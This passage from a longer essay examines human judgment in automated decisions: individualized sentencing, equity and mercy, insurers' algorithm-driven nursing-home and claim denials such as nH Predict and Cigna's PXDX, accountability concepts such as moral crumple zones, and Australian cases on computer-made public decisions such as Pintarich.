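Daly, in *Artificial Administration in Action*, reads the decision as an attempt to adapt a bureaucratic tool to the moral judgment of sentencing. The tool is least suited to deciding what an offender deserves, because his likelihood of reoffending has no bearing on how much he is to blame for this crime. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, thinks predictive algorithms are incompatible with individualized justice. She argues that their authority comes from patterns in a population, whereas courts have traditionally earned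 theirs by evaluating the person carefully.

### More facts, a rule that misfires, and a rule relaxed

"Individualized sentencing" runs together three reasons for letting a judge depart from a rule.

Individualized judgment lets a judge consider relevant facts that a sentencing rule leaves out. Suppose a rule sets 12 to 18 months for stealing $10,000 to $20,000 from an employer, and a bookkeeper has taken $14,000. The judge would give a longer sentence if she learned that the money was a collection for a dead colleague's children, and a shorter one if she learned that the bookkeeper had returned half of it before anyone noticed. A more detailed rule could cover either fact, but nobody can list all such facts in advance.

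Equity corrects a rule when applying its words would give the wrong result. Aristotle argues in the *Nicomachean Ethics* (Book V, chapter 10) that laws have to be general, but no general statement is right about every case. When a case falls under the law's words but not under what the lawmaker had in mind, an equitable judge decides as the lawmaker would have done if he had been there. Aristotle compares this to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit the stone. Suppose a statute adds five years for anyone who "uses a firearm" in a drug deal, and an addict with no money trades a hunting rifle for some pills. The statute's words cover him, but the lawmakers were worried about people who might shoot someone, and he used the rifle as money. A judge who knows what the rule is for can see this without knowing anything about his childhood.

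When a judge shows mercy, nothing is wrong with the rule. A woman has cheated a dozen pensioners out of their savings, and the rule sets a sentence of three years, which is what she deserves. While she was awaiting trial, her only son drowned. The judge thinks she has suffered enough and gives her two years. Her son's death didn't make the fraud less serious, and the lawmakers wouldn't have written a different rule if they had considered offenders who lose a child.

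The *Woodson* plurality grouped "compassionate or mitigating factors" in a single phrase, but the two differ. Waxton's threat was a mitigating factor, because a man who joins a robbery in fear of his life is less to blame for it. Compassion might have been a reason to spare Waxton too. The difference between mitigation and compassion matters when someone proposes to improve a system by giving it more data. A risk tool with a thousand variables might have data on the collection for the children, but it would be no better at identifying the rifle as a form of payment.

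### Is mercy unjust?

In *Equity and Mercy* (1993), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum notes that Aristotle's word for equity, *epieikeia*, meant both judging the particular case accurately and judging it leniently. She asks why the Greeks expected these to coincide, since an accurate judgment may not be a lenient one. Her answer, which owes much to the Roman philosopher Seneca, is that living well is difficult, and that a judge who follows how a person came to do wrong will usually find poverty, fear or bad luck. The judge still finds the offender at fault, but she understands him somewhat as a reader understands a character in a novel, knows that she has faults of her own, and punishes him less than she justly could.

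Jeffrie Murphy had raised a serious difficulty for this in *Forgiveness and Mercy* (1988), which he wrote with Jean Hampton. If the offender's history makes him less blameworthy, he deserves a lighter sentence, and the judge who gives it is being just rather than merciful. If he deserves the full sentence, a judge who gives him less is being unjust. Mercy is therefore either part of justice or a departure from it, and a judge should not depart from justice. Murphy allows that private people can be merciful. A creditor can forgive a debt because the money is owed to him, but a judge enforces the law on behalf of everyone else, so the punishment isn't hers to waive.

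The first half of this objection applies to Nussbaum's judge. Once she has understood the man's poverty and fear, it is hard to say whether she is being merciful or has realized that he is less to blame than she thought. The drowned son is a better example for a defender of mercy, because his death has no bearing on the fraud.

John Tasioulas addresses the second half in *Mercy* (2003). He thinks that giving wrongdoers what they deserve is one of several reasons that bear on punishment. Concern for the wrongdoer's welfare is another, and it can be a strong one when the wrongdoer has repented or suffered greatly. A judge who lets this concern outweigh desert still recognizes that what the woman deserves matters. On this view, Murphy is mistaken to treat any sentence below the deserved one as a wrong. A stronger reason can justify a lighter sentence, just as it can justify breaking a lunch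 appointment to take someone to hospital.

One could also doubt that justice ever requires an exact number of months. If the pensioners' losses justify anything up to three years, the judge wrongs nobody by imposing two. The federal table fits this view, since it allows any sentence from 210 to 262 months for Booker's original box. Mercy of this kind means treating someone less harshly than justice permits. Murphy's dilemma has much less force against it than against treating someone less harshly than justice requires.

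Neither reply refutes his point about the creditor. A benefits official who decides not to reclaim an overpayment is giving away public money, however kind his reasons. Someone must have given him the power to do that, as the US Constitution gives the president the power to pardon.

### Judges who could stand in the dock

None of this yet shows that a human must be the one to depart from the rule. In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, Binns (2022) argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve what he calls individual justice, which means assessing each case on its own merits without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. A system that learns from past cases only generalises from them.

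Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson give a different argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019). They expect machines to become better than people at avoiding errors, so they base their case for human judges on equality between citizens. In a democracy, they argue, whoever judges should also be liable to judgment, so that the judge and the defendant could in principle change places. A juror who convicts a man of theft lives under the same law and may think "there but for the grace of God go I". Software can't go to prison, so it doesn't meet this condition.

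Role-reversibility explains why Seneca's judge should remember her own faults, but it requires less than it seems to. A federal judge from a wealthy family is subject to the same drug laws as the man in front of her, yet she may be unable to imagine being him. The official who approves ninety files without reading them could lose his job and need benefits next year. Both satisfy role-reversibility without giving anyone individual attention. Role-reversibility is a reason to have a fellow citizen decide, even one who never makes an exception.

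### The same file before fifty judges

In *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argues that decisions we call individual usually rest on generalisations we have stopped noticing. A judge who spares a man from prison because he has a steady job and a loyal wife is assuming that such men reoffend less. COMPAS scores rest on the same sort of assumption, but one that people can test. Loomis's judge would have been generalising even without the score, because he also cited Loomis's record on supervision.

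Schauer's argument seems right about prediction, and it makes Binns's definition look too strict for any human to meet. But a judge can still take account of a fact that nobody expected, which a program restricted to the variables its designers chose cannot do. The argument is also weaker when the judge is assessing blame. To decide what Woodson deserved, the judge has to think that anyone who takes part in a robbery under a threat of death is less to blame. That is a principle rather than a statistic, so it would hold even if nobody had been in that position before.

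A more damaging objection is that judges who have discretion disagree widely. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use the word "noise" for unwanted variation between judgments of the same case. They cite a 1974 study in which fifty federal judges sentenced the same imaginary offenders. Sentences ranged from one to ten years for a heroin dealer and from five to eighteen years for a bank robber. In a 1981 study, 208 federal judges read the same descriptions of sixteen cases and agreed unanimously on prison in only three. The average prison term was seven years, and two judges picked at random would differ by an average of 3.8 years for the same case.

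Kahneman and colleagues also cite evidence from real courts, where the guidelines seem to have helped:

| Period | Status of the guidelines | Difference between judges |
|---|---|---|
| 1986–87 | Not yet in general use | Two judges' sentences differ by 17%, or 4.9 months |
| 1988–93 | Binding | Two judges' sentences differ by 11%, or 3.9 months |
| Shortly before *Booker* | Binding | A relatively harsh judge adds 2.8 months |
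| After *Booker* | Advisory | A relatively harsh judge adds about twice as much |

The last two rows come from Crystal Yang's study of nearly 400,000 defendants and use a different measure from the first two, so the two pairs can't be read as one series. Yang's figures bear out the Justice Department's fear. The gaps are months rather than years because these studies compare judges' averages over many cases. A judge who is harsh on drugs and soft on fraud can have the same average as a colleague who is the opposite, even though the two would give a drug dealer very different sentences.

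Noise is a particular problem for mercy. If one judge would take a year off the bereaved woman's sentence and the judge next door wouldn't, whether she serves that year depends on the court's scheduling. Defenders of discretion can't justify this difference as a necessary result of treating people as individuals, since all fifty judges were considering the same person.

But a low level of noise doesn't show that a system is treating people well, either. North Carolina's automatic death sentence had no noise once the jury had convicted. The man who fired the gun and the man who waited in the car got the same penalty. A study comparing judges would have missed this problem, because it can only detect similar cases that get different sentences.

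Courts can also reduce noise without going back to binding rules by combining several independent judgments, as Kahneman and colleagues recommend. If the judges are independent, the expected gap between two panels is the gap between two single judges divided by the square root of the panel size, so panels of three would bring 3.8 years down to about 2.2. Each judge could still respond to the drowned son. But this would take three times as much of judges' time, and most defendants would still find the remaining gap shocking.

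### Testing for real exceptions

A human serves these purposes only if she is allowed to depart from the rule, learns enough about the person being sentenced to see why she might do so, and sometimes does.

Woodson's jury failed the first condition because it had no lawful choice of sentence. Federal judges before *Booker* also failed it in most cases, because the law assumed that the guidelines had already taken everything relevant into account. A judge who sees only three bars on a COMPAS chart fails the second condition because she has not learned enough. What a judge must learn depends on the reason for the exception. The addict's judge needs to know the facts of the deal and something about why the statute exists, while the bereaved woman's judge needs to know what has happened to her.

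The third condition resembles an override rate, which can't show whether a reviewer improves accuracy. It is more useful here because the question is whether exceptions happen at all. Any general rule will sometimes give the wrong result, and a judge who has sentenced two thousand people without ever leaving the range has probably stopped looking for reasons to. Wisconsin's corrections department expects its staff to disagree with risk tools like COMPAS in about 10% of cases, and a rate of zero would be a bad sign. But making 10% a target would be a mistake. Staff who were below it late in the year would look for exceptions to make, and exceptions can easily be wrong, as most of the bail judges' overrides were.

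A better check would use pairs of files. In one pair, the files would be identical except for a fact that ought to matter, such as whether the rifle was for protection or payment. In another, they would differ only in something that shouldn't matter, such as the offender's name or the day of the hearing. Judges who give different sentences in the first pair but not the second are individualizing. If their sentences differ as much in both pairs, they are only adding noise.

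This works for individualized judgment and equity, where some answers are better than others. It works less well for mercy, because on most accounts nobody is entitled to it, and a judge who refuses the bereaved woman has not made a mistake. A court could only check that its judges have the power to be merciful, that they use it and explain why, and that mercy doesn't go mostly to defendants who are charming and have expensive lawyers.

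### Could software be equitable or merciful?

There is a good case that a language model could exercise equity. Aristotle's question is what the lawmaker would have said about the case at hand, and a model that had read the debates on the firearms statute could give a sensible answer about the rifle. It might do so more reliably than a tired judge at the end of a long list. It could also apply the same exception to the next addict who pays with a gun, in any courtroom, something the fifty judges could not do.

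One objection to letting a model make exceptions to a statute is that an exception overrides what the legislature wrote, which requires authority. Another is that a model used in every court would make the same mistake everywhere. If it got the statute's purpose wrong, no defendant could hope for a judge who understood it better. These objections are reasons to let a judge accept or reject the model's reading, and perhaps to use more than one model, but they don't show that a model can't identify cases where applying a rule would defeat its purpose.

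Whether software could be merciful depends on what mercy is. If Tasioulas is right that mercy is a response to reasons such as repentance and suffering, a program could look for those reasons and weigh them against the seriousness of the crime. It might make no difference to a defendant who went home a year earlier whether a judge or a program had made the decision. If mercy instead requires a judge who knows her own faults and could have been a defendant herself, no program can show it, however lenient its sentences are.

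The objection that a program can only follow its instructions, so its leniency would be just another rule, applies to human judges too. A program that took a year off one sentence in twenty at random wouldn't be merciful, and one that took a year off for every bereaved offender would be applying a bereavement discount. But if a judge would do for the next bereaved fraudster what she did for this one, she is also following a rule, and if she wouldn't, the next one can ask why not. The difference is that when a legislature sets the discount and software applies it, the legislators have been merciful to a class of people they will never meet, and nobody has been merciful to the woman being sentenced in particular. If she has a claim to be considered in person, a human has to consider her, and she has to accept the risk that her sentence will depend on which judge she gets.

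## Nursing-home coverage denials in the United States: someone to hold responsible

When an American insurer stops paying for a patient's nursing-home care, it can be much harder to say whose decision it was than when a judge sentences a defendant. The judge announces her decision in open court, under her own name, and a higher court can reverse it.

### Frances Walter's 16.6 days

In June 2019, Frances Walter, 85, was in a Wisconsin nursing home with a shattered shoulder. She lived alone and was allergic to pain medicine. She was insured through Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the federal health insurance scheme for older Americans. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, had hired a company called NaviHealth to manage nursing-home care.

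In a 2023 series reproduced on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page, Casey Ross and Bob Herman of STAT, a health news site, traced what happened to Walter. NaviHealth's software, nH Predict, compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with those of six million earlier patients, and estimates when the patient will be ready to leave. It estimated that Walter would be ready in 16.6 days. On the 17th day, Security Health Plan stopped paying. According to that month's medical notes, her pain was at the top of the scale and she could not dress, use the bathroom or push a walker without help.

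At NaviHealth, a care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, normally entered a patient's details into the software. The coordinator also gathered the medical records and could recommend a denial. STAT does not identify who entered Walter's details. Two days before the denial, a NaviHealth medical director, one of the doctors who review cases for the company, cited the 16.6 days in asserting that Walter had recovered too much to qualify for more care.

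Walter appealed, and a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that she was owed thousands of dollars for more than three weeks of treatment. By then she had spent her life savings and enrolled in Medicaid, the public scheme for people with little money. Ross says in Marketplace's *When a senior is ill, can an algorithm decide length of care?* (2024) that the reversal took about a year and a half and about 0.2% of people in her position appeal and get that outcome. The appeal settled who should pay for her care, but not whether the coordinator, the doctor or NaviHealth had done anything wrong.

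UnitedHealth Group, the largest American health insurer, bought NaviHealth in 2020, after Walter's denial, so its management of the company can't explain that decision. But internal documents that STAT obtained show how managers later held staff to the software's estimates. In 2022, coordinators had a target of keeping their patients' stays within 3% of the days the software had projected, and in 2023 the target became less than 1%. To meet the 2023 target, a coordinator whose ten patients had estimates totaling 100 days had to keep their combined stays under 101 days. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said the company fired her partly for missing the target. NaviHealth replied that it used the target as one of several measures and did not apply it to any individual patient's care.

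Families sometimes screamed at Lynch. She told them she was only a messenger and that a doctor made the final decision. But when other coordinators complained that a doctor kept rejecting their recommendations for more care, a supervisor told them the doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing".

### Who decides, according to UnitedHealth

In its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), UnitedHealth Group says that a coordinator may approve care, but only a physician medical director may deny it, after reviewing the patient's own clinical information. NaviHealth employs about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors, who train for eight to twelve weeks. UnitedHealth describes nH Predict as a tool for planning care.

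If that is right, a qualified human makes every denial. A coordinator acting alone can only err in the patient's favour, which seems to protect patients, but a coordinator with a 1% target has a reason not to approve extra days, and the case then goes to a doctor who may not read her notes. STAT's sources also said coordinators had less authority than UnitedHealth describes, because the doctor had the final word on extra care as well as on denials. Even if a doctor makes every denial, the estimate could largely determine which patients doctors deny.

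A court in Minnesota may have to decide whether that counts as a doctor's decision. The estate of Gene Lokken, who was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle, and other patients and their families are suing UnitedHealth. They allege that nH Predict has a 90% error rate (Wisconsin Law Journal, 2025). They base that figure on successful appeals, which are a poor sample of all denials.

The judge dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws they relied on. The surviving claim was that UnitedHealth broke its own contracts, which said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide insurance claims. If UnitedHealth had promised nothing about physicians, the plaintiffs would have had much less to sue over.

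In March 2026, an *Order* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota required UnitedHealth to hand over documents about nH Predict's design goals, coordinators' pay and performance reviews, and the company's internal AI Review Board. The order also cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after hospital stays more than doubled after it began using NaviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. That increase can't be attributed to the software alone, because UnitedHealth began using NaviHealth's reviewers at the same time.

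UnitedHealth Group denied the allegations in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September. At that point, the court had not allowed the plaintiffs to sue on behalf of other patients. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) had given them until 31 December 2026 to request this permission and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. These dates may change because the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) extended one deadline in September and asked both sides to propose further changes.

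### 1.2 seconds per denial

Doctors at another insurer, Cigna, signed denials much faster. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that a Cigna system called PXDX checks whether a test or treatment is on the company's approved list for the patient's diagnosis. If it isn't, the claim can go to a medical director, who rejects it without opening the patient's file. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

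A former Cigna doctor said, "We literally click and submit." One medical director denied 121,000 claims in those two months. Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many cases they had handled.

Cigna sent Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, a denial letter with a medical director's signature. The letter said that his $350 vitamin D test was not medically necessary, although the test had confirmed a deficiency. He appealed twice, and Cigna paid after an outside doctor examined his records.

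Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. That denial is hard to reconcile with an average of 1.2 seconds per case, and Cigna did not answer detailed questions about the figures. It also said that nobody lost care, because these reviews take place after treatment. That distinguishes its patients from Walter, who needed the care her insurer was refusing to fund, but they still get the bill.

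The people who wrote the list had much more influence over denials than the people who signed the letters. In 2014, Cigna staff considered adding a test for nerve damage to PXDX. They estimated that the change would save about $2.4 million by rejecting more than 17,800 claims a year that the company had been paying. Cigna added the test. It had in effect decided those claims before any patient submitted them, but each denial letter would carry a doctor's name.

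### Four senses of accountability

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens describes accountability as a relationship in which someone must explain and justify their conduct to a body that can question and judge them and perhaps impose consequences. People also use the word more loosely, and a demand that "someone must be accountable" for Walter's denial could mean four things.

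Holding someone responsible for the denial could mean that they must explain it to an authority, such as the judge who found it speculative. It could mean that they are morally to blame, which depends on what they knew and what they could have done. It could mean that they are legally liable, so a court can punish them or make them pay, sometimes without proof of fault. Or it could mean that they have a duty to fix the problem, by paying for Walter's care and changing whatever cut it off too early.

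Explaining a denial, being legally liable for it, being to blame for it and having a duty to correct it are four different things. A company can pay compensation without explaining its decision, and a doctor can be to blame without facing a court. A manager who joined last week is not to blame for Walter's denial but may still have a duty to correct it. Davidovic's distinction between accountability and responsibility separates explanation from the other three but groups those three together.

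| Who | What they could explain | When they would be to blame | Legal liability | What they could fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care coordinator | What she entered and recommended | If she left out facts that supported a longer stay | Unlikely | Her own recommendation |
| Medical director | Why the patient no longer qualified | If he signed without reading the file | Possible, including action against his licence | The individual denial |
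| Managers who set targets | Why stays should match the estimate | If they knew the target would cut off patients who still needed care | Rare for them personally | The targets and caseloads |
| NaviHealth | How the software makes its estimate | Philosophers disagree about blaming companies | Depends on its contracts and the law | The software and the review process |
| Insurer | Why it accepted the result | As for NaviHealth | Owes any benefits wrongly withheld | The payment, and its choice of contractor |

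The medical director is the most natural person to explain one denial, but he may not know how the software produced the estimate of 16.6 days. A manager can explain the targets but has probably never heard of Walter. Giving all four jobs to the medical director because his name is on the decision would leave some of them undone.

### Sponges and crumple zones

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish wrote about the danger of holding the nearest human responsible in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and Elish applies the term to a person who takes the blame for an automated system they barely controlled.

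The crash of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows how this can happen. The car was driving itself at night when it killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel to take over if necessary, but she was looking at her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had not designed it to expect people crossing outside a crosswalk. The company had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, and had reduced the crew from two to one.

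The Board named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing cause. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Vasquez was at fault because watching the road was her job. But other people had decided to make one tired human the main protection against software that didn't account for pedestrians there, and none of them faced a criminal charge. A person can therefore deserve some blame and still be a moral crumple zone, if she is also blamed for other people's decisions.

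An organisation deliberately creates a liability sponge, whereas a moral crumple zone can form without anybody planning it. Cigna's doctors resemble liability sponges, though it is unclear how much liability they have absorbed. Their signatures may have helped the company more by letting it present a mismatch between two codes as a doctor's judgment. Lynch is closer to a moral crumple zone, since families blamed her for denials that she could neither issue nor, by her account, prevent.

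### How people divide the blame

Experiments suggest that people tend to blame a machine less when a human was also involved. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues had participants read about cars that killed a pedestrian while a human and a machine shared control. When only one of them made a mistake, participants blamed that one more. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than they would have blamed a human in the same position. The Tempe crash fits this pattern. Adding a human to a faulty system may reduce the pressure to repair it, even if that person doesn't prevent any accidents.

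People may also be more lenient toward someone who delegates to a machine. In *Hiding Behind Machines* (2022), a laboratory experiment by Till Feier, Jan Gogoll and Matthias Uhl, participants could punish decision-makers whose choice to delegate a task had led to harm. Those who had delegated to a machine escaped punishment more easily than those who had delegated to another person. An executive who buys software might benefit from the same leniency.

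A doctor who works with the software faces different incentives. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer gave 2,000 Americans stories about a patient who was harmed after an AI system advised a doctor on a drug dose. When the AI recommended the standard dose, participants judged doctors who followed the advice more favourably than those who rejected it. In a later study of radiologists by Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025), mock jurors were more likely to side with a patient if an AI had spotted the abnormality that the radiologist missed.

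These results concern doctors treating patients, and a jury might be less forgiving of a doctor who works for the insurer. The participants were also not deciding real cases. But the studies suggest that threatening reviewers with blame could backfire. If reviewers get into trouble for disagreeing with the software, those who fear liability have a good reason to agree with it, whatever the patient's condition.

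### What a responsible reviewer needs

Crootof and colleagues' four conditions for responsibility (power, information, judgment and time) give a better test of accountability than a signature does.

People who have the power to approve more care must also be free to use it. Walter's medical director presumably could have supported a longer stay. A coordinator who can approve extra days but risks her job if she does so too often has much less power than her job description suggests.

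A reviewer can have plenty of information and still lack the facts needed to judge a case. KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* describes a patient named Sullivan, whose surgical wound still needed a new dressing every day when UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for her nursing home. Her nH Predict report left out both the wound and her inability to climb stairs. A doctor who relied on that report could not properly answer for the denial, but might be to blame for not looking further.

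The condition of judgment requires a reviewer with relevant training and an organisation that wants the reviewer to use it. One NaviHealth training document told coordinators how to respond if a nurse objected that a patient wasn't safe to leave. They were to say that the projection came from similar patients and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" The question is sensible if the coordinator listens to the answer. NaviHealth says it wanted to draw out evidence for a longer stay, but former coordinators told STAT that the talking points glossed over how much patients differ.

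Time is the easiest condition to check. Cigna's 1.2 seconds would not be enough to read a patient's name and diagnosis. A NaviHealth coordinator who usually had 27 patients, and 40 in one recent week, said it was impossible to process everything correctly.

If one of these conditions is missing, most of the blame should move to whoever removed it, so the test must also require that sanctions can reach the people who designed the process. Even a reviewer with the full file and enough time can answer only for the cases she reviewed, not for a list used to reject 17,800 claims a year. If only the reviewer can be penalized, a company's cheapest response to a scandal is to replace her and continue using the list.

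A regulator could apply the test to a sample of denials that patients later overturned. It could compare the length of each file with the time the reviewer had it open, and find out what had happened to colleagues who often refused to deny care. It could also ask what consequences the managers who set the targets had faced for the overturned denials. Lynch said her supervisor at NaviHealth told her that too many of her patients were appealing. Coordinators should not be judged by that number, because they can lower it by discouraging appeals.

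### Would it be enough to make the company pay?

Holding the insurer responsible, rather than any individual, could avoid most of these problems. Under strict liability, an insurer would have to pay for every wrongful denial, and Walter would not need to prove what the medical director had read. The insurer has the money, chooses the software and sets the caseloads, and it could work out for itself whether human reviewers were worth their salaries. It would have no reason to hire a sponge, because having an employee to blame would no longer protect it.

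This would work well for compensation, but its effect on the insurer's behaviour depends on how many patients come forward. Cigna estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PXDX denial. Suppose it wrongly refuses twenty claims of $350, and one patient appeals and wins. If Cigna only has to pay that claim, it keeps the other $6,650. In general, if a share *p* of wrongful denials leads to a payment, the payment must be at least 1/*p* times the amount withheld to make wrongful denials unprofitable. Here that is twenty times, or $7,000. The law professors Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell defend this rule in *Punitive Damages* (1998). Patients may be more likely to appeal if the denial was wrong, which would lower the multiple. A regulator could also lower it by auditing denials without waiting for appeals.

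American law is far from this for Medicare Advantage. In the Minnesota case, only the contract claims survived. *Appeals court tosses lawsuit accusing UnitedHealth of misleading seniors* (Hilton, 2026) reported in July that a different court had rejected a challenge to the marketing of UnitedHealth's plans, again because federal law overrides state law. UnitedHealth also wants to argue that the rates it files with the government limit the damages it could owe. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the patients' lawyers say the company raised this defence too late.

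Strict liability would not be enough, even with generous damages, because it makes the company pay without requiring it to explain the denial. It is convenient for plaintiffs partly because nobody has to establish what went wrong, but a company might therefore settle a thousand claims without learning that its software fails to account for wounds. Payment can also come too late. Walter needed more days of care in June 2019, and some patients die before their appeals end.

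But these gaps don't show that accountability requires a person to review every case. A company could appoint an investigator to explain a denial afterwards, and name an executive who must answer for the software and can change it. Patients who can't wait need someone on call with the power to restore payment quickly. The strongest reason to have a doctor review each case beforehand is error correction, since she might prevent a wrong denial. If she is there only so that somebody can be blamed, the rival view is right that the patient would be better off with a company that has to pay.

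### California's SB 1120 and the Medicare rules

Lawmakers have mostly responded by requiring that a clinician make the decision. Many states already barred insurers from rejecting a claim on medical grounds unless a doctor had reviewed it, which is why Cigna had doctors click to sign denials in batches.

California's SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, is more specific. It covers health insurers that use AI or other software to judge whether care is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the relevant field, may make that decision, and they must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The software also may not base its determination solely on data about groups of other people.

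A doctor who rejects fifty claims in ten seconds would clearly break this rule. SB 1120 addresses power, information and judgment, but it does much less about time. It sets no minimum time the physician must spend on a case and doesn't mention performance targets. Its duties fall on the insurer, which can face administrative penalties, and a health plan that wilfully breaks the rules commits a crime. The law therefore gives the decision to a clinician but applies most of the sanctions to the organisation. This is better than making the clinician liable for a process she didn't design, provided the regulator examines that process and doesn't just check that a physician signed.

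Since 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage insurers to base decisions about medical necessity on each patient's circumstances, and to have a physician or other suitable professional review a denial before issuing it. The federal agency in charge told STAT that insurers may use software to help predict the length of a stay, but can't end coverage based on the prediction alone. A clinician must reassess the patient first.

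The word "alone" raises the same difficulty as "solely" in the GDPR. A medical director who cites 16.6 days and adds that the patient has recovered enough has not relied on the prediction alone, at least on paper. The requirement to reassess the patient is more useful, because an auditor can look for a current examination and compare it with the denial. The agency can fine insurers or stop them from enrolling new members, but STAT reports that the fines usually have little effect on an insurer's finances and that enrolment bans are rare.

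The federal rules also matter most for patients like Walter. Because federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans, a Californian with the same injury and the same kind of insurance probably couldn't rely on SB 1120.

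## A computer-generated tax letter in Australia: human authorship of public decisions

Lawmakers who require a doctor to sign an insurance denial mostly want a better decision, or someone to answer for it. A public decision binds people in the name of a whole community, so one might also want a member of that community to have made it. In 2018 an Australian court had to rule on whether the tax office had made a decision when its computer produced a letter that no official had read.

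### The letter to Joseph Pintarich

Joseph Pintarich filed four years of tax returns late. In November 2014 the Australian Taxation Office sent him a bill for $1,156,787.72, including about $335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to waive all the interest. The Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) describes the office's response.

Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart, discussed the request with Pintarich by phone. Pintarich remembered Celantano saying that if he paid by February it would "all be over and done with". Pintarich asked for that in writing so that he could take it to his bank. Celantano's note of the call instead records that the office wanted the tax paid in full while it considered the interest.

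To confirm the arrangement, Celantano keyed some details into one of the office's hundreds of template letters. The resulting letter was dated 8 December and carried a deputy commissioner's name. In it, the office agreed to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015 and called this a "payout figure" that included interest. The sum was only about $17,000 more than the tax itself. Celantano did not read the letter before it went out, and he later could not explain how the sentence about interest had got there.

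Pintarich's bank lent him the money because of the letter, and he paid on the last day. In February his accountant learned that the tax office was still considering whether to waive the interest. The office refused most of the request that May, demanded another $344,604.90, and later told Pintarich that it had issued the letter in error. In May 2016 it agreed to waive part of the interest, partly because the letter had led him to borrow. It refused to waive the rest because he had also received account statements that showed the interest still growing.

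Pintarich argued that the office had used up its power over the interest when it sent the letter, so it could not decide the matter again in 2016. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains that the case therefore depended on whether the letter was a decision to waive the interest.

### The majority and Justice Kerr

All three judges thought the natural reading of the letter favoured Pintarich, but he lost by two to one. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision requires "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" as well as an outward act that expresses it. Celantano had reached a conclusion about when Pintarich could pay but not about waiving the interest, partly because he wrongly believed he could not waive more than $75,000. The two judges accepted that people might find the result unfair and that it could make official letters harder to rely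 on, but they thought the situation was unlikely to arise often.

Justice Kerr disagreed, holding that a person can make a decision without intending to. If Celantano had dictated a letter and signed it without noticing that the typist had got the text wrong, nobody would doubt that he had made a decision. Kerr would have asked whether the officer was following the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand his action as a decision. Without such a test, an agency could disown its own letters by pointing to a difference between what an officer thought and what he sent. Kerr also noted that the bank might have lent money it would otherwise have refused. He doubted that such cases would stay rare, because government departments already relied on automated systems to make decisions in bulk.

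Both opinions seem partly right. Nobody at the tax office had decided to give up more than $300,000 of public money, and a sentence in a template seems an odd reason to say that somebody had. But Pintarich had done what the office asked in its letter, and it is hard to see why he should bear the cost of its mistake. The law could accept both points by holding that no human decided to waive the interest but that the office must honour the letter anyway. The judges had raised estoppel, a doctrine that can stop someone from going back on a statement that another person has relied on. They then refused to let Pintarich argue it so late, because the tax office might have called different evidence at the trial.

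In this case, the requirement that a decision involve human thought protected the agency, although people usually propose such a requirement as a protection against machines. The agency could keep benefiting from its automated letters while disclaiming the one that cost it money.

### Making the computer's decision the minister's

Australian migration law takes the opposite approach. Section 495A of the Migration Act, which dates from 2001 according to LSJ's *Computer says no*, lets the immigration minister arrange for computer programs under the minister's control to make decisions that the Act gives to the minister. Migration Alliance's *DIBP administrative decisions by computer* (2014) quotes a further rule that the law treats the minister as having made any decision the program makes. In 2012 a senator asked what authority allowed the use of a computer program in SkillSelect, a scheme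 for inviting skilled workers to apply for visas. The department replied, in the Parliament of Australia's *Question Taken on Notice* (2012), that section 495A covered the invitations too.

Other Australian laws have similar provisions. Under section 101B of the *National Health Act 1953* (AustLII), the minister may use computer programs controlled by the department's secretary, which puts one more person between the minister and the result.

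A section like this removes the problem that defeated Pintarich, because a decision can be valid without anyone's mental process. A disappointed applicant can challenge it as the minister's decision. But making the minister the legal author doesn't mean the minister has thought about a student's application. Whether any human is the author in a fuller sense depends on how the program came to produce that result.

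The immigration department told The Koala News that automated processing can extend to granting a visa, but a human officer always makes the decision to refuse one (*Home Affairs confirms computer-assisted processing used in student visa system*). This rule is sensible if its purpose is to protect applicants from mistakes, since few of them would object to being granted a visa. It would be strange if the purpose were to ensure that public decisions have a human author, because Australia acts in its own name whether it grants a visa or refuses one.

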